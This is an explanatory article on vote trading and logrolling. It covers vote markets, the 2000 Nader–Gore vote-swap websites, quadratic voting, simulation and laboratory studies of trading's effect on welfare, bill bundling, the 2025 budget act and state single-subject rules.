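Many people who accept logrolling still reject the sale of votes. For legislators, the most obvious difference is who benefits. If legislator 2 sells a vote on A for $3 and keeps the money, legislator 2's district loses $2 and gets nothing in return. If legislator 1's district instead pays the $3 into a road fund for legislator 2's district, the deal looks much more like a logroll, even though it still involves money. The main problem with the first deal is therefore the legislator's private gain.

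That does not explain what is wrong with citizens selling their own votes, since they have no constituents to betray. One common explanation is that the rich could buy more influence than the poor, but *Vote markets, democracy and relational egalitarianism* argues that vote markets would be wrong even without this problem. It holds that buying and selling votes is incompatible with treating one another as equals who each have views about what the group should decide.

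Exchanging votes may do better by this standard than selling them for cash, which gives up a say in one decision without gaining a say in another. People who exchange votes gain influence over another decision in return, and their views about what the group should do still matter. But a group of voters with nothing to exchange would have reason to complain that others did not treat it as an equal.

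### When citizens swap votes

A dispute over the 2000 presidential election forced an American court to consider whether swapping votes resembles selling them. In nearly every state, the candidate with the most votes wins all of that state's votes in the Electoral College, which chooses the president. Many supporters of Ralph Nader, the Green Party candidate, lived in states where the race between Al Gore and George W. Bush was close, and they feared that voting for Nader would help Bush win. But Nader needed more than 5 per cent of the national vote to qualify his party for federal funding in future elections.

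Two websites offered a solution, which *Porter v. Bowen* (Fisher, 2007) describes in detail. A Nader supporter in Florida, for example, could promise to vote for Gore if a Gore supporter in Massachusetts promised to vote for Nader. Gore would gain a vote where he needed one, and Nader's national total would stay the same. The Massachusetts vote was very unlikely to affect who won that state, but votes from any state counted towards Nader's 5 per cent.

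One of the sites, voteswap2000.com, matched 5,041 people. Nobody knows how many kept their promises, because the ballot was secret. The site called a swap "just a friendly agreement" and warned users that some people would abuse the system. It could not check where people lived or stop them from making several swaps with different e-mail addresses. It also excluded voters in states that merely leaned towards one candidate, such as Georgia and California, so the chance to trade depended on where people lived.

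Four days after the site opened, California's secretary of state, Bill Jones, threatened its owners with prosecution for "corruption of the voting process". They immediately stopped matching voters. The owners of the other site, votexchange2000.com, did the same when they heard about the threat.

In 2007, a federal appeals court ruled that Jones had violated the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Judge Fisher, who wrote the opinion, accepted that California had valid reasons to prevent fraud and corruption, but found that these did not justify shutting down the swaps completely. JURIST's *US appeals court rules California wrong to shut down 2000 vote-swapping websites* (2007) reports that the court rejected the comparison with corruption partly because the swaps involved no illicit financial dealings. Jones did not have to pay damages, because the law had not been clear in 2000.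 Officials in two other states had also concluded that laws against buying votes applied to such websites.

In *First Amendment Right To Create Vote Swap Site*, the legal scholar Eugene Volokh thought the court's analysis was generally right. He took it to confirm that the Constitution sometimes, but certainly not always, protects speech that offers or creates an agreement.

Trading votes can therefore be a felony when North Dakota legislators do it and protected speech when citizens do. The arguments about records and trust help explain the difference, because citizens do not vote on behalf of constituents and nobody needs to read their voting records to hold them to account. But swaps can still harm people who take no part in them. If enough swaps had succeeded in Florida, Bush's supporters would have lost the election.

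### Quadratic voting with equal credits

Giving every voter the same number of credits answers only some of these objections. People who think everyone should have the same say in every decision will still object, because one voter can cast four votes on a question while another casts one. Supporters can reply that everyone has the same budget overall.

Credits also leave the difficulty of comparing people unresolved. How a voter divides credits shows how much each question matters to that voter relative to the other questions, not relative to how much it matters to other voters. Someone who cares mildly about everything has as many credits as someone whose home and job are both at stake. Legislator 1 would have no reason to divide the credits differently if all of that legislator's payoffs were a tenth as large. Equal credits therefore avoid the need to compare people's welfare, but they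 weaken the claim that the side with more welfare at stake will win.

Quadratic voting helps a permanent minority much more than logrolling does. Suppose everyone on the committee that rejected the clinic had 16 credits to spend on the four projects. Members 4 and 5 could spend all their credits on the clinic and cast four votes each. Members 1, 2 and 3 care equally about all four projects, so each might cast two votes on every project. The clinic would then pass by eight votes to six.

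The minority could still lose. If members 1, 2 and 3 expected this, they could each spend nine credits to cast three votes against the clinic and defeat it nine to eight. That would leave each with only seven credits for the other three projects. If they cared about the clinic more than anything else, they could use all their credits and win 12 to eight.

Quadratic voting largely removes the objection about misleading records, because nobody has to vote against their own view of a project. But the number of votes a representative casts can still mislead. A representative who spends no credits on a bill may not care about it, or may care a great deal but expect it to pass or fail anyway. Constituents would need to know why before they could judge the decision.

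Deliberative democrats think that casting four votes for a proposal justifies it no better than casting one. They could accept quadratic voting as a way to decide after a debate, just as many of them accept ordinary voting. But it may encourage less discussion than vote trading, because legislators who want to trade have to find out what their colleagues need, while voters with credits can decide how to use them without talking to anybody.

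Spending credits in quadratic voting is not comparable to bribery, because voters get nothing from anyone in return. Representatives who spend their credits on the issues that matter most to their constituents are using their power to serve them.

But voters could still make deals with their credits. Two representatives could each promise to cast extra votes for the other's project, and most objections to logrolling would then apply. A secret ballot would make such promises hard to check, but it would also prevent constituents from seeing how their representatives voted.

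## How often trades raise or lower total welfare

Examples like the committee of three show that a trade can raise or lower total welfare, but they don't show which is more common. To find out, researchers have simulated thousands of random committees, applied the theory to opinion surveys and watched people trade in laboratories. Most of their models suggest that a typical trade under majority rule lowers total welfare, although it raises welfare under some patterns of preferences.

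### Ten thousand random committees

Charroin and Vanberg simulated committees of three and five members to compare majority rule with unanimity. They drew each member's payoff from each project at random between −2 and 2, so gains and losses were equally likely and equally large on average. They generated 10,000 sets of payoffs for each combination of committee size and number of projects.

If everyone votes sincerely, majority rule does better than unanimity in these committees. With three members, one project in eight has unanimous support and brings each member 1 on average, so unanimity gives each member an average of 1/8 per project. Majority rule passes those projects too, plus the three in eight that two members support and one opposes. These bring the committee an average of 1 in total, or 1/3 per member, which adds another 1/8. Majority rule therefore gives members twice as much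 as unanimity. The ratio rises to six with five members and 70 with nine, because larger groups are rarely unanimous.

The computer then let the members trade, starting from the results of sincere voting. Members took turns proposing a deal that reversed the results on two to six projects. A deal was possible only if everyone in it gained and they had enough votes to reverse those results while everyone else voted sincerely. Each member chose the deal that brought them the most, whatever it did to others. The committee voted on those projects immediately, so nobody could break a promise, and the next member took a turn. Trading stopped when no deals remained.

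Charroin and Vanberg illustrate the effect with three projects.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Project A | −4 | −4 | 2 | −6 |
| Project B | 5 | −2 | −1 | +2 |
| Project C | −4 | 4 | 3 | +3 |

Under majority rule with sincere voting, only project C passes, for a total of 3. Voters 1 and 3 can then agree to pass A and B as well. Each of them gains 1, but voter 2 loses 6, so the total falls to −1. Under unanimity, all three projects fail with sincere voting, for a total of 0, but the voters can agree to pass B and C together. That gives them 1, 2 and 2, for a total of 5. In this example, majority rule therefore produces the higher total only when voters don't trade.

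The simulations produced the same reversal when there were enough projects. The next table shows average payoffs per project, scaled so that unanimity with sincere voting scores 1. The last column gives the score for passing exactly the projects that raise total welfare.

| Committee | Majority, sincere | Majority, trading | Unanimity, sincere | Unanimity, trading | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
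| 3 voters, 3 projects | 2 | 1.84 | 1 | 1.24 | 2.17 |
| 3 voters, 18 projects | 2 | 1.52 | 1 | 1.87 | 2.17 |
| 5 voters, 9 projects | 6 | 3.75 | 1 | 3.73 | 6.66 |
| 5 voters, 18 projects | 6 | 2.98 | 1 | 4.84 | 6.66 |

With five voters and 18 projects, trading halved the score under majority rule and raised the score under unanimity almost fivefold. Unanimity scored higher than majority rule in all the simulations with three voters and nine or more projects, and in all those with five voters and 12 or more projects.

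The number of projects matters because the number of possible deals grows much faster. Three projects form three pairs, but 18 form 153. In a committee with three members, any given pair has a one in eight chance of benefiting every member if both projects pass, the same chance as a single project. The committee can therefore expect fewer than one such pair among three projects but about 19 among 18 projects, although many of those 19 overlap.

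Under unanimity, where every member has a veto, these extra opportunities can only help. Under majority rule, they also give members more chances to gain at someone else's expense. Allowing deals to cover more than three projects adds little to either effect. When Charroin and Vanberg raised the limit from two projects to three, scores changed, but they hardly changed when the limit rose further.

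The simulated members agree instantly and never hold out for better terms. Real people do hold out, as Buchanan and Tullock warned, so these scores show what unanimity could achieve if bargaining took no time or effort.

### What an average trade costs outsiders

*Equilibria and group welfare in vote trading systems* (Jones, 2025) uses a simple model to show why trades under majority rule do more harm than good on average, which is hard to see from the simulations. A committee, usually of 11, votes on two issues. Each voter has a preference on each issue between −1 and 1. Voters gain that amount if the issue passes and lose it if the issue fails, so reversing a result changes their payoff by twice the strength of their preference. Two voters may swap votes, with one giving up a vote on the first issue in exchange for the other's vote on the second.

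Most theories of vote trading assume that everyone knows everyone else's preferences. In Jones's model, voters know only how preferences are spread across the population, so a trade may achieve nothing because the partner would have voted that way anyway or because the vote was not pivotal. When voters are equally likely to be on either side of an issue and both sides feel equally strongly, Jones shows that voters are in equilibrium if they follow the obvious strategy of offering a vote on the issue they care about less for a vote on the issue they care about more.

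The harm falls on the voters outside the trade. A swap can change the result on an issue only if the majority leads by one vote and the two traders are on opposite sides. The majority therefore also has one more member than the minority among the outsiders. If both sides care equally on average, reversing the result makes the outsiders as a group lose as much as the issue is worth to one average voter. This is true in a committee of any odd size, because the other outsiders' gains and losses cancel out on average.

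When a trade reverses two results, the outsiders lose twice the average intensity, while each trader gains only the difference between their own two intensities. If intensities are spread evenly from 0 to 1, the average intensity is 0.5 and the average difference is 0.33, so on average the two traders together gain 0.67 and the outsiders lose 1.

The table compares this case with two others that Jones analyses, one with mostly weak preferences and one with mostly strong ones. Gains and losses are in units of intensity, on the assumption that the trade reverses both results. The last column is the share of trades that Jones would expect to help the group, given only one trader's preferences.

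| Preferences | Average intensity | Average gain per trader | Average loss to outsiders | Trades expected to help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly weak | 0.33 | 0.27 | 0.67 | 24.5% |
| Spread evenly | 0.50 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 11.1% |
| Mostly strong | 0.67 | 0.27 | 1.33 | None |

In the evenly spread case, a trader's partner gains 0.33 on average, so the trader must gain more than 0.67 to outweigh the outsiders' loss of 1. Only one trade in nine meets that condition. In the group with mostly strong preferences, the trader would have to gain more than 1.07, which is impossible when intensities cannot exceed 1.

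These percentages describe what one could expect before knowing the partner's preferences, and some trades turn out better. In a committee of three with evenly spread intensities, when two members make a trade that benefits them both, their gains exceed the third member's loss in 4 cases out of 15, or about 27 per cent, so most such trades still lower total welfare.

Jones finds it surprising that trading does better when most people care little, because earlier research suggested that it works best when intensities vary widely. The two findings are compatible if variation is measured relative to the average intensity. The average gap between two intensities is 0.27 both in the group where most people care little and in the group where most care strongly, but that is 80 per cent of the average intensity in the first group and only 40 per cent in the second.

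### Trades over real political opinions

Because real preferences are less tidy than these examples, Jones applied the model to the American National Election Studies, a large survey that asked people in 2020 how strongly they supported or opposed various policies, on a scale from 1 to 7. Ten questions were suitable, including ones on vaccine requirements in schools, background checks for gun buyers and a universal basic income. Jones paired each issue with every other and worked out which trades voters with these opinions would offer in an imaginary committee.

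Across the 45 pairs, about a third of trades would be expected to help the group, and the average effect was −0.08. In an earlier draft, *Equilibria and Group Welfare in Vote Trading Systems* (2024), Jones examined only one pair, government action on inequality and the overall level of regulation, and found that 38.5 per cent of trades would be expected to help. Trading looks better with these opinions than in the evenly spread case, but harmful trades are still more common than helpful ones.

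The survey's scale may hide some cases where trading would help most. Someone whose livelihood depends on a policy and someone who just feels strongly about it can both choose 7, so their preferences count as equally intense in the model. People may also choose 7 for policies that would barely affect them, which could make trading look better or worse than it is. Legislators, who answer to districts and parties, may have quite different preferences from the public.

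### When trades help

By the same arithmetic, trading works well when a few people care a great deal about each issue and everyone else hardly cares. Suppose each issue has an intensity of 1 for one voter in ten and 0.05 for the rest, regardless of which side they are on. The average intensity is then 0.145. If two voters each give up an issue worth 0.05 to win one worth 1, they gain 1.90 between them, and the outsiders lose 0.29 on average.

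That calculation depends on the outsiders being almost evenly divided. In Tullock's township, nearly all outsiders oppose each road repair, so their small losses add up instead of cancelling out and can exceed the gains from the repair.

Trading can also help when the people on one side of an issue care much more than those on the other. In one of Jones's examples, voters are equally likely to support or oppose each issue, but opponents would lose, on average, five times as much as supporters would gain. Majority rule passes about half of these issues, although most of them lower total welfare. About 95 per cent of trades are expected to help the group, and the average effect is +1.02.

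In this example, some voters can gain by giving up either of their votes. Most people who want an extra vote intend to use it to vote no, so if a voter who opposes both issues gives one vote away, it will probably still be cast as a no. Jones also analysed a version in which all the voters pair off at random. The benefits were smaller because each trade was less likely to matter. In the other examples, letting everyone trade made little difference.

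Trades that help the group usually bring the traders the largest gains, so a charge on trading could screen out many of the others. When intensities are spread evenly, a charge that deterred everyone with less than 0.67 to gain would leave only the trades expected to help. A single charge would not work when one side cares more than the other. Jones calculates that in extreme cases some voters would even have to be paid to trade. Whoever set the charge would also need to know how intensities are distributed.

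### Deals that people make and refuse

The simulations assume that people make any trade that benefits them. Charroin and Vanberg tested this assumption with 144 participants at Heidelberg University, half of whom voted by majority rule and half by unanimity. In each of 18 rounds, groups of three had up to three minutes to vote on three projects. They could see everyone's payoffs and intended votes, message each other, and break promises. The groups changed after every round, so nobody could build a reputation. Participants earned about €21 on average.

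Two of the situations under majority rule show the kinds of deal on offer. The numbers are changes from the result of sincere voting.

| | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 | Total | Groups that made the deal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deal that helps the group | +6 | −6 | +12 | +12 | 9 of 24 |
| Deal that hurts the group | +3 | +6 | −15 | −6 | 3 of 24 |

Across the whole experiment, groups using majority rule made about 45 per cent of the predicted deals that would raise the total payoff and 22 per cent of those that would lower it. Slightly more than half of the predicted deals that people made raised the total, even though the researchers had designed more situations in which deals would lower it.

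This is only weak evidence that people are reluctant to hurt others. The helpful deals were worth 15 to 21 points in total to the two traders, while all but one of the harmful deals were worth 12 or less. When Charroin and Vanberg took the traders' own gains into account, the effect on the whole group no longer made a clear difference to whether participants traded. Participants may not have bothered with deals that brought them little. Skipping those deals would still protect outsiders, for the same reason that a charge on trading would.

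Trades also failed because people could not arrange them or did not trust each other. Under unanimity, participants made 74 per cent of the predicted deals that required two people to vote against their own preferences, but 55 per cent of those that required three. When the predicted deal covered all three projects, they made it 23 per cent of the time. Some participants promised a vote, then changed it at the last moment, when their partner could no longer do the same.

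Groups took longer to vote under unanimity, and in 24 per cent of cases they passed nothing. They reached the highest possible total payoff less often than groups using majority rule. But they more often reached an outcome where nobody was worse off than if every project had failed, and where no member could gain more without another losing. This fits the simulations, in which unanimity needed many more than three projects to overtake majority rule.

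An experiment by Lehmann-Waffenschmidt and Reina (2003), which Charroin and Vanberg summarise, had results more favourable to unanimity. Groups of three had to agree on one of 28 numbers, each worth a different amount to each person, over several rounds so that they could exchange favours. Groups that needed unanimous agreement found the best outcomes even when the task was complicated, while groups that needed only two votes sometimes settled on worse ones.

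Conversation seems to help people avoid the worst results of vote trading. McKelvey and Ordeshook (1980) tested Riker and Brams's prediction that a series of trades could leave everyone worse off. According to Charroin and Vanberg, participants in one version of the experiment could talk freely, while those in the other exchanged ballots in binding trades. Some outcomes were worse for everyone, but these were much less common when people could talk. A group that talks can look for a better overall result, whereas two people exchanging ballots need to consider only their own trade. In Casella and Palfrey's later experiment, students traded through offers on a screen and often undid each other's gains.

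Participants in Heidelberg relied on conversation too. Fewer than 8 per cent of deals under majority rule, and fewer than 4 per cent under unanimity, were made without messages. But talking also helped participants arrange the harmful deals, and it did not stop them from breaking their promises.

### When the result depends on the number of votes

Trading works differently when every vote affects the result, not just the one that creates a majority. Suppose ten people divide an arts budget between music and theatre in proportion to their votes. Each vote moves a tenth of the budget, no matter how the others vote, so six votes for music give it 60 per cent of the money.

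One person might gain 100 if the whole budget went to music instead of theatre, while another might gain 20 if it all went to theatre. If the music lover buys the other's vote, a tenth of the budget moves to music. The buyer gains 10 and the seller loses 2, so any price between 2 and 10 leaves both better off. Other people's trades can't make the vote worthless, as they can in an ordinary vote market.

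In *Strategic vote trading in power sharing systems* (2017), Xefteris and Ziros study a two-party election under power-sharing, where voters benefit in proportion to their favourite party's share of the vote. Voters can buy and sell votes for money, and nobody knows anyone else's preferences. In one equilibrium, everyone trades, and voters who care more buy votes from those who care less. On average, trading leaves no voter worse off than a ban on trading would.

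Casella and Macé explain that this result also depends on each voter being equally likely to favour either party. Other people's trades then help a voter as often as they hurt that voter. Majority rule lacks this balance even when voters are equally likely to be on either side, because a trade between two people matters only if it overturns a majority, and with an odd number of voters, most of those outside the trade belong to that majority.

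The result changes when everyone knows everyone else's preferences. In *Strategic vote trading under complete information*, Xefteris and Ziros (2018) find an equilibrium in which the strongest supporter of each party buys all the other votes. Casella and Macé add that, in a large electorate, the parties' shares then depend on how much those two buyers care, not on how many people agree with them.

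Suppose 10 people prefer music and have about 10 at stake each, while 90 prefer theatre and have about 9 at stake each. Without trading, theatre gets 90 per cent of the budget, and the group's total payoff is 739. With trading, music gets about 53 per cent because its keenest supporter cares slightly more than theatre's, and the total falls to about 436. A small minority can therefore gain far too much influence under power-sharing too.

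Most research on power-sharing concerns the sale of votes for money. Jones describes a 2023 model by Samsonov, Solé-Ollé and Xefteris in which people instead trade votes for votes, and the number of votes for a reform determines how far it goes. Votes then behave more like ordinary goods, because each one changes the result a little. The model suits decisions that come in degrees, such as the size of a subsidy, but not yes-or-no choices such as whether to build a bridge.

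In *Vote Trading in Power-Sharing Systems*, Tsakas, Xefteris and Ziros (2021) had laboratory participants buy and sell votes for money under both power-sharing and majority rule. As the theory predicted, trading raised welfare under power-sharing and lowered it under majority rule when people had preferences of similar intensity. But Casella and Macé report that some participants under power-sharing lost from trading even in the long run, although the theory had predicted that nobody would.

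## When several measures go into one bill

Bundling protects legislators from broken promises like those in the Heidelberg experiment, because all the measures in a bill pass or fail together. Trading across separate bills is also risky because the second bill may never come to a vote, as Gilbert points out in *Single Subject Rules and the Legislative Process* (2006).

A single bill also removes the need for the spare coalition member in Carrubba and Volden's model. In a legislature of five, three members are enough if all their measures are in one bill, because any member who deserted would lose their own measure too. The public pays for fewer projects, but more legislators are left out.

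### When everyone gains

Casella and Macé describe a group of *n* voters and *n* measures. Each measure is worth *H* to one voter and costs every other voter *L*, so it fails by *n* − 1 votes to one. If all the measures go into one bill, each voter gains *H* once and loses *L* on each of the other *n* − 1 measures. Everyone is better off when

*H* > (*n* − 1)*L*

The right-hand side is also the total loss that one measure imposes on everyone except its sponsor. So in this symmetrical case, voters approve the full bundle only if each measure raises total welfare.

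But a majority can leave the others out. Suppose five voters each lose 1 from every measure except their own.

| Value of each measure to its sponsor | Full bill: each voter's result | Three-measure bill: each sponsor | Three-measure bill: each of the other two | Three-measure bill: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | +2 | +4 | −3 | +6 |
| 3 | −1 | +1 | −3 | −3 |

When *H*, the value of each measure to its sponsor, is 6, all five voters would gain from the full bill, but three of them would gain twice as much from a bill containing only their own measures. When *H* is 3, everyone rejects the full bill, but the smaller one passes and lowers total welfare. *H* must be only half as large for a bare majority's bill to pass as for a bill that includes everyone's measures. Putting a trade into one bill makes the trade more reliable but doesn't help the voters left out of it.

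### What the person who writes the bill can add

Suppose the chair adds a measure that costs every voter 1 to the three-measure bill in the first row. On its own, the measure would fail unanimously. But the three sponsors would still gain 3 each from the whole bill, so they vote for it and it passes. Casella and Macé observe that no explicit exchange of votes would have produced this result.

Gilbert calls such an addition a rider and distinguishes it from a logroll. In his example, a committee of three controls which bills reach a legislature of ten, and the other seven members cannot amend them.

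| | Each of the seven other members | Each committee member | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure A | 5 | 3 | 44 |
| Measure B | −4 | 5 | −13 |
| Both | 1 | 8 | 31 |

With separate votes, A would pass unanimously and B would fail seven to three. The committee puts both into one bill, and all ten members vote for it because each prefers it to no bill. The seven who oppose B each end up 4 worse off than with separate votes and get nothing in return. A logroll, by contrast, leaves a majority better off than separate votes would.

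That difference is in how a measure gets its votes, not in how it affects total welfare. If B were worth 10 to each committee member instead of 5, passing both measures would produce total welfare of 46, more than the 44 from A alone.

### How three unpopular policies can pass in halves

A drafter who can split measures as well as combine them has even more power. *Slicing and Bundling* (Câmara and Eguia, 2017) describes a proposer who has no vote but wants three voters to approve policies on education, gun control and taxes. Each voter gains 3 from one policy (voter 1 from education, voter 2 from gun control and voter 3 from taxes) and loses 2 from each of the other two.

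Each policy fails two to one by itself. All three together would leave every voter worse off by 1, so that bill would fail unanimously. The proposer could pass any two policies as a bundle, but the remaining one would fail. To pass everything, the proposer cuts each policy in half and writes three bills.

| Bill | Voter 1 | Voter 2 | Voter 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of education and half of gun control | +0.5 | +0.5 | −2 |
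| Half of education and half of taxes | +0.5 | −2 | +0.5 |
| Half of gun control and half of taxes | −2 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| All three bills | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Voted on separately, each of the three bills passes two to one. Each voter gains 0.5 from two of the bills and loses 2 from the third, a net loss of 1, so all three voters would have rejected the same policies as a single bill.

No voter can avoid a loss by refusing to cooperate. If voter 1 rejected the two bills that include education, both would fail, but voters 2 and 3 would still pass the third bill, leaving voter 1 with −2 instead of −1. Riker and Brams's traders faced the same dilemma, except that here the proposer arranges the trades.

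Câmara and Eguia prove a more general result for platforms that would fail as a single bill but contain something that could pass. Under majority rule, the proposer's best set of bills leaves a majority of voters no better off than if nothing had passed. If a majority were better off, the proposer could add a little more of an unpopular policy to one of the bills.

In the model, the proposer knows everyone's preferences exactly, controls the agenda completely and can divide policies into portions of any size. Dividing a gun law this way is harder than scaling back a road programme.

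One remedy is to limit the proposer to a single bill. If voters rank the policies in the same order and differ only in how much they like or dislike them, this limit leaves every voter at least as well off as no limit. With several bills, the proposer can use each one to win over different voters. Câmara and Eguia regard this result as an argument for omnibus bills, which combine many measures.

When voters rank the policies differently, as in the three-voter example, the limit helps some voters and hurts others. The proposer's best single bill would contain two whole policies and half of the other. Two voters would break even, and the third would lose 2.5 instead of 1.

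### Bundles that go against the majority on most issues

*It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (Jones, Chervenak and Christakis, 2023) measures how far bundling can move a group away from what majorities want on each issue. In the paper's model, every voter gains or loses the same amount from every issue, so there are no differences in intensity and no reason to trade votes.

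In one example, seven voters consider a bundle of nine issues. Each voter likes four issues and dislikes five, so all seven reject the bundle. But their 28 likes give seven of the issues four supporters each, so the unanimous vote blocks seven measures that each have majority support.

Putting popular and unpopular issues in separate bills can make the outcome worse. In another example, 13 voters consider 21 issues, 11 of which have majority support. If those 11 go into one bill and the remaining ten into a second, the first bill fails 11 to two and the second passes ten to three.

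Jones and colleagues constructed these examples to be extreme. Randomly assembled bundles do slightly more good than harm, but much less good than separate votes. On the scale used here, 100 per cent means that every voter gets their way on every issue, and 0 is the average result of tossing a coin. With 101 voters and 101 evenly contested issues, one big bundle scores about 0.6 per cent by their formula. Separate votes would score about 8 per cent.

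The danger is greater when someone groups issues into bills in order to defeat the majority. Jones and colleagues tested this with answers to 11 policy questions in the American National Election Studies. They simulated 1,000 committees, each with ten Democrats, ten Republicans and 11 others, and searched every possible way of dividing the issues into bills. In every committee, some division made the majority lose on more than half of the issues. The worst division usually defeated the majority on seven or eight of the 11 issues, and in one committee it did so on ten.

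These are worst cases, because they assume that the agenda setter knows everybody's views, can group the issues freely and faces no amendments. The researchers also dropped the four questions on which people agreed most, which probably made the committees easier to manipulate.

Overriding a majority can sometimes raise total welfare. In the committee of three, the bundle of A and B overrides the majority on both projects but raises total welfare by 2. Jones and colleagues give every issue the same weight, so their results cannot show how often bundling brings such gains.

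### A budget act that passed by one vote

The budget act that President Trump signed on 4 July 2025 combined tax cuts, reductions in Medicaid and food assistance, and more money for defence and immigration enforcement. The Senate passed it by 51 votes to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. Senate rules encourage such packages because a budget reconciliation bill needs only a simple majority, while opponents can block most other bills unless 60 senators vote to end debate.

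Lisa Murkowski, a Republican senator from Alaska, could have defeated the bill by switching sides, and Republican leaders changed it to win her vote. The final version let states with very high error rates in food assistance payments, including Alaska, put off paying a share of the benefits. It also raised a tax deduction for Alaskan whaling captains from $10,000 to $50,000. Murkowski said afterwards that she did not like the bill and that it would not benefit people in many other parts of the country, but that she had tried to take care of Alaska's interests.

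The Alaskan provisions were part of a logroll by Gilbert's definition, because Murkowski gave her vote in return for them. Since everything was in one bill, she did not have to trust her colleagues to pass a separate Alaska bill later, and they could not lose her vote after Alaska had received its benefits.

The deal also had a side effect that simple models leave out. The food assistance provision applied to states with high error rates and did not name Alaska, so it also covered other states and gave states near the threshold less reason to reduce their errors.

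### One subject per bill

Congress has no general rule against combining unrelated measures, but 43 state constitutions contain some form of single-subject rule, which usually limits each bill to one subject. Gilbert traces the rule to a Roman law of 98 BC, and New Jersey adopted the first general American version in 1844.

*Against the Single-Subject Rule for the Citizen Initiative* (Marshfield, 2026) examines 63 debates at state constitutional conventions to find out what the rule's supporters wanted. They mainly worried about laws that benefited particular people or places. Early state legislatures spent much of their time granting divorces, chartering companies and giving money to individual towns. Scholars estimate that such laws made up about 90 per cent of those Indiana passed in 1849 and 1850. Legislators had strong reasons to trade votes for these benefits, much as legislators 1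 and 2 do for roads.

A strict single-subject rule would stop the proposer in Câmara and Eguia's example from combining education with gun control, but it is hard to decide what counts as one subject. *The Single-Subject Rule* (Briffault, 2019) quotes a Michigan court's view that almost any statute could be split into several bills, and a Pennsylvania court's view that any two subjects can count as one if the subject is defined broadly enough. Judges have usually deferred to legislatures, and Maryland's courts found only two violations in 139 years. However, courts in several states have become stricter in recent decades.

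Gilbert proposes a test based on votes instead of topics. A court would ask whether each part of a bill would pass by itself if all legislators kept their promises to each other. In the committee of three, A and B would meet the test because legislators 1 and 2 have agreed to support them. A rider would fail because its opponents have not promised to vote for it. Gilbert admits that judges would have to guess what legislators had agreed to, but he thinks they could usually make an educated guess.

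The test would allow harmful logrolls as well as beneficial ones. Gilbert accepts this because courts cannot tell the two apart and because he believes logrolling tends to do good. He also argues that the losers can sometimes offer a member of the coalition a better deal, although this is less likely when time is short or the losers have little to offer.

The simulations of vote trading give reason to doubt that logrolling is usually beneficial, and Gilbert himself says that only empirical evidence can settle its precise effects. His argument about openness is stronger. When one bill contains the whole compromise, the public can see both sides of it, which partly eases the worry that traded votes mislead constituents.

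Briffault is also wary of strict enforcement, which could prevent compromises that legislators need to pass difficult but important laws. He told CSG Midwest's *Capital Closeup* (2024) that "stapling unrelated things together" may be how deals have to get done.

A case from North Dakota suggests that measures do not always need to be combined in one bill to pass. The state's supreme court struck down an omnibus budget bill in 2023 because it covered more than one subject. Legislators returned for a special session that October and passed most of the bill's contents again as separate bills. Either those measures had majority support all along, or legislators kept their bargains without a single bill. We cannot tell from one case how many compromises the single-subject rule prevents, because there is no record of deals that legislators never attempt.

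### When voters write the laws

Many states let citizens propose laws and put them to a statewide vote, and most of these states apply a single-subject rule to the proposals too. In *A Theory of Direct Democracy and the Single Subject Rule* (2010), Gilbert and the legal scholar Robert Cooter argue that courts should apply the rule more strictly to these proposals than to legislatures' bills. Legislators can bargain over what goes into a bill, but hundreds of thousands of voters can only accept or reject what is on the ballot.

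Cooter and Gilbert would let two measures share a ballot question only if voters' support for one depends on whether the other becomes law. CSG Midwest describes a 2020 proposal in North Dakota that combined ranked-choice voting, an independent commission to draw electoral districts, and easier voting for soldiers overseas. Most people's views on soldiers' ballots probably do not depend on who draws the districts, so their test would require separate questions.

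The exception for connected measures matters because separate votes work badly when people's support for one measure depends on whether another passes. Voters might want more teachers only if a tax rise pays for them, and higher taxes only if the money goes to teachers. If they vote on the two questions separately but at the same time, they may approve the teachers and reject the tax. *A problem with referendums* concludes that voting on the questions in sequence, or trading votes, can prevent the worst of these results, and that legislatures can do both more easily than the public can.

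Critics warned that Cooter and Gilbert's test would lead cautious courts to strike down many more proposals. Cooter and Gilbert defended it as precise and objective in *Reply to Hasen and Matsusaka* (2010). According to the research that Marshfield reviews, current practice is neither precise nor objective. When courts enforce the rule strictly, the best predictor of a judge's decision is whether the judge agrees with the proposed policy.

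The same research suggests that voters are good at deciding whether a package is better than the status quo, at least when both sides campaign hard. Marshfield therefore wants courts to be lenient with general policies and strict with local or private benefits. When a proposal goes too far, he would rather courts split it into separate questions than remove it from the ballot.

### Dividing the question and vetoing one item

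A legislature can also break up a bundle during debate. Under *Robert's Rules of Order*, a standard American guide to running meetings, any member can demand separate votes when one motion contains unrelated resolutions. Legislator 3 could use this procedure, called dividing the question, to defeat both A and B if everyone then voted sincerely. Legislators 1 and 2 could still pass both projects by voting as they had agreed, but they would have to trust each other again.

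In *On Division of the Question* (1972), Kadane assumes that preferences are separable and voting is sincere. He proves that if the chair divides every amendment, a series of successful amendments can lead from any starting point to the outcome that majorities favour issue by issue, after which no further amendment can succeed.

It may be that nobody wants that outcome. Kadane imagines three measures, each of which takes a dollar from a different voter and gives 30 cents to each of the other two. Each passes two to one, and everyone ends up 40 cents poorer. All three voters would rather reject the measures as a package, but automatic division prevents this. Kadane suggests the committee might do best to adjourn.

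Bundling can also defeat measures that most people want. Suppose a state proposes ten reforms, and a different 6 per cent of voters strongly object to each. If voters decide on each reform separately, each passes with 94 per cent of the vote. If the objectors would reject any package containing the reform they oppose, a bill combining all ten gets only 40 per cent and fails.

Kadane found a similar pattern in nine state constitutional revisions from 1967 to 1969. Voters rejected all five revisions submitted as single packages. The other four states divided their revisions into a total of 37 questions, and voters approved 35 of them. Packaging may not explain the difference, because the states chose how to present their revisions and the rejected packages may have been more controversial to begin with.

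An item veto lets a governor strike out part of a bill and sign the rest. This makes bundling a less reliable way to enforce a trade, because the governor could approve the road in legislator 1's district and cancel the one in legislator 2's. By Gilbert's count, 43 governors have this power, but only Washington's can use it on bills other than spending bills. Elsewhere, legislators can still combine a measure the governor opposes with one the governor badly wants, as long as neither spends money and the courts accept that both concern the same subject.

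## Spreading a fixed budget of votes over several issues

If all voters receive the same budget of votes or credits and can spend more of it on the decisions they care about most, they can show how strongly they care without finding a logrolling partner or relying on someone to draft a bill that bundles issues together.

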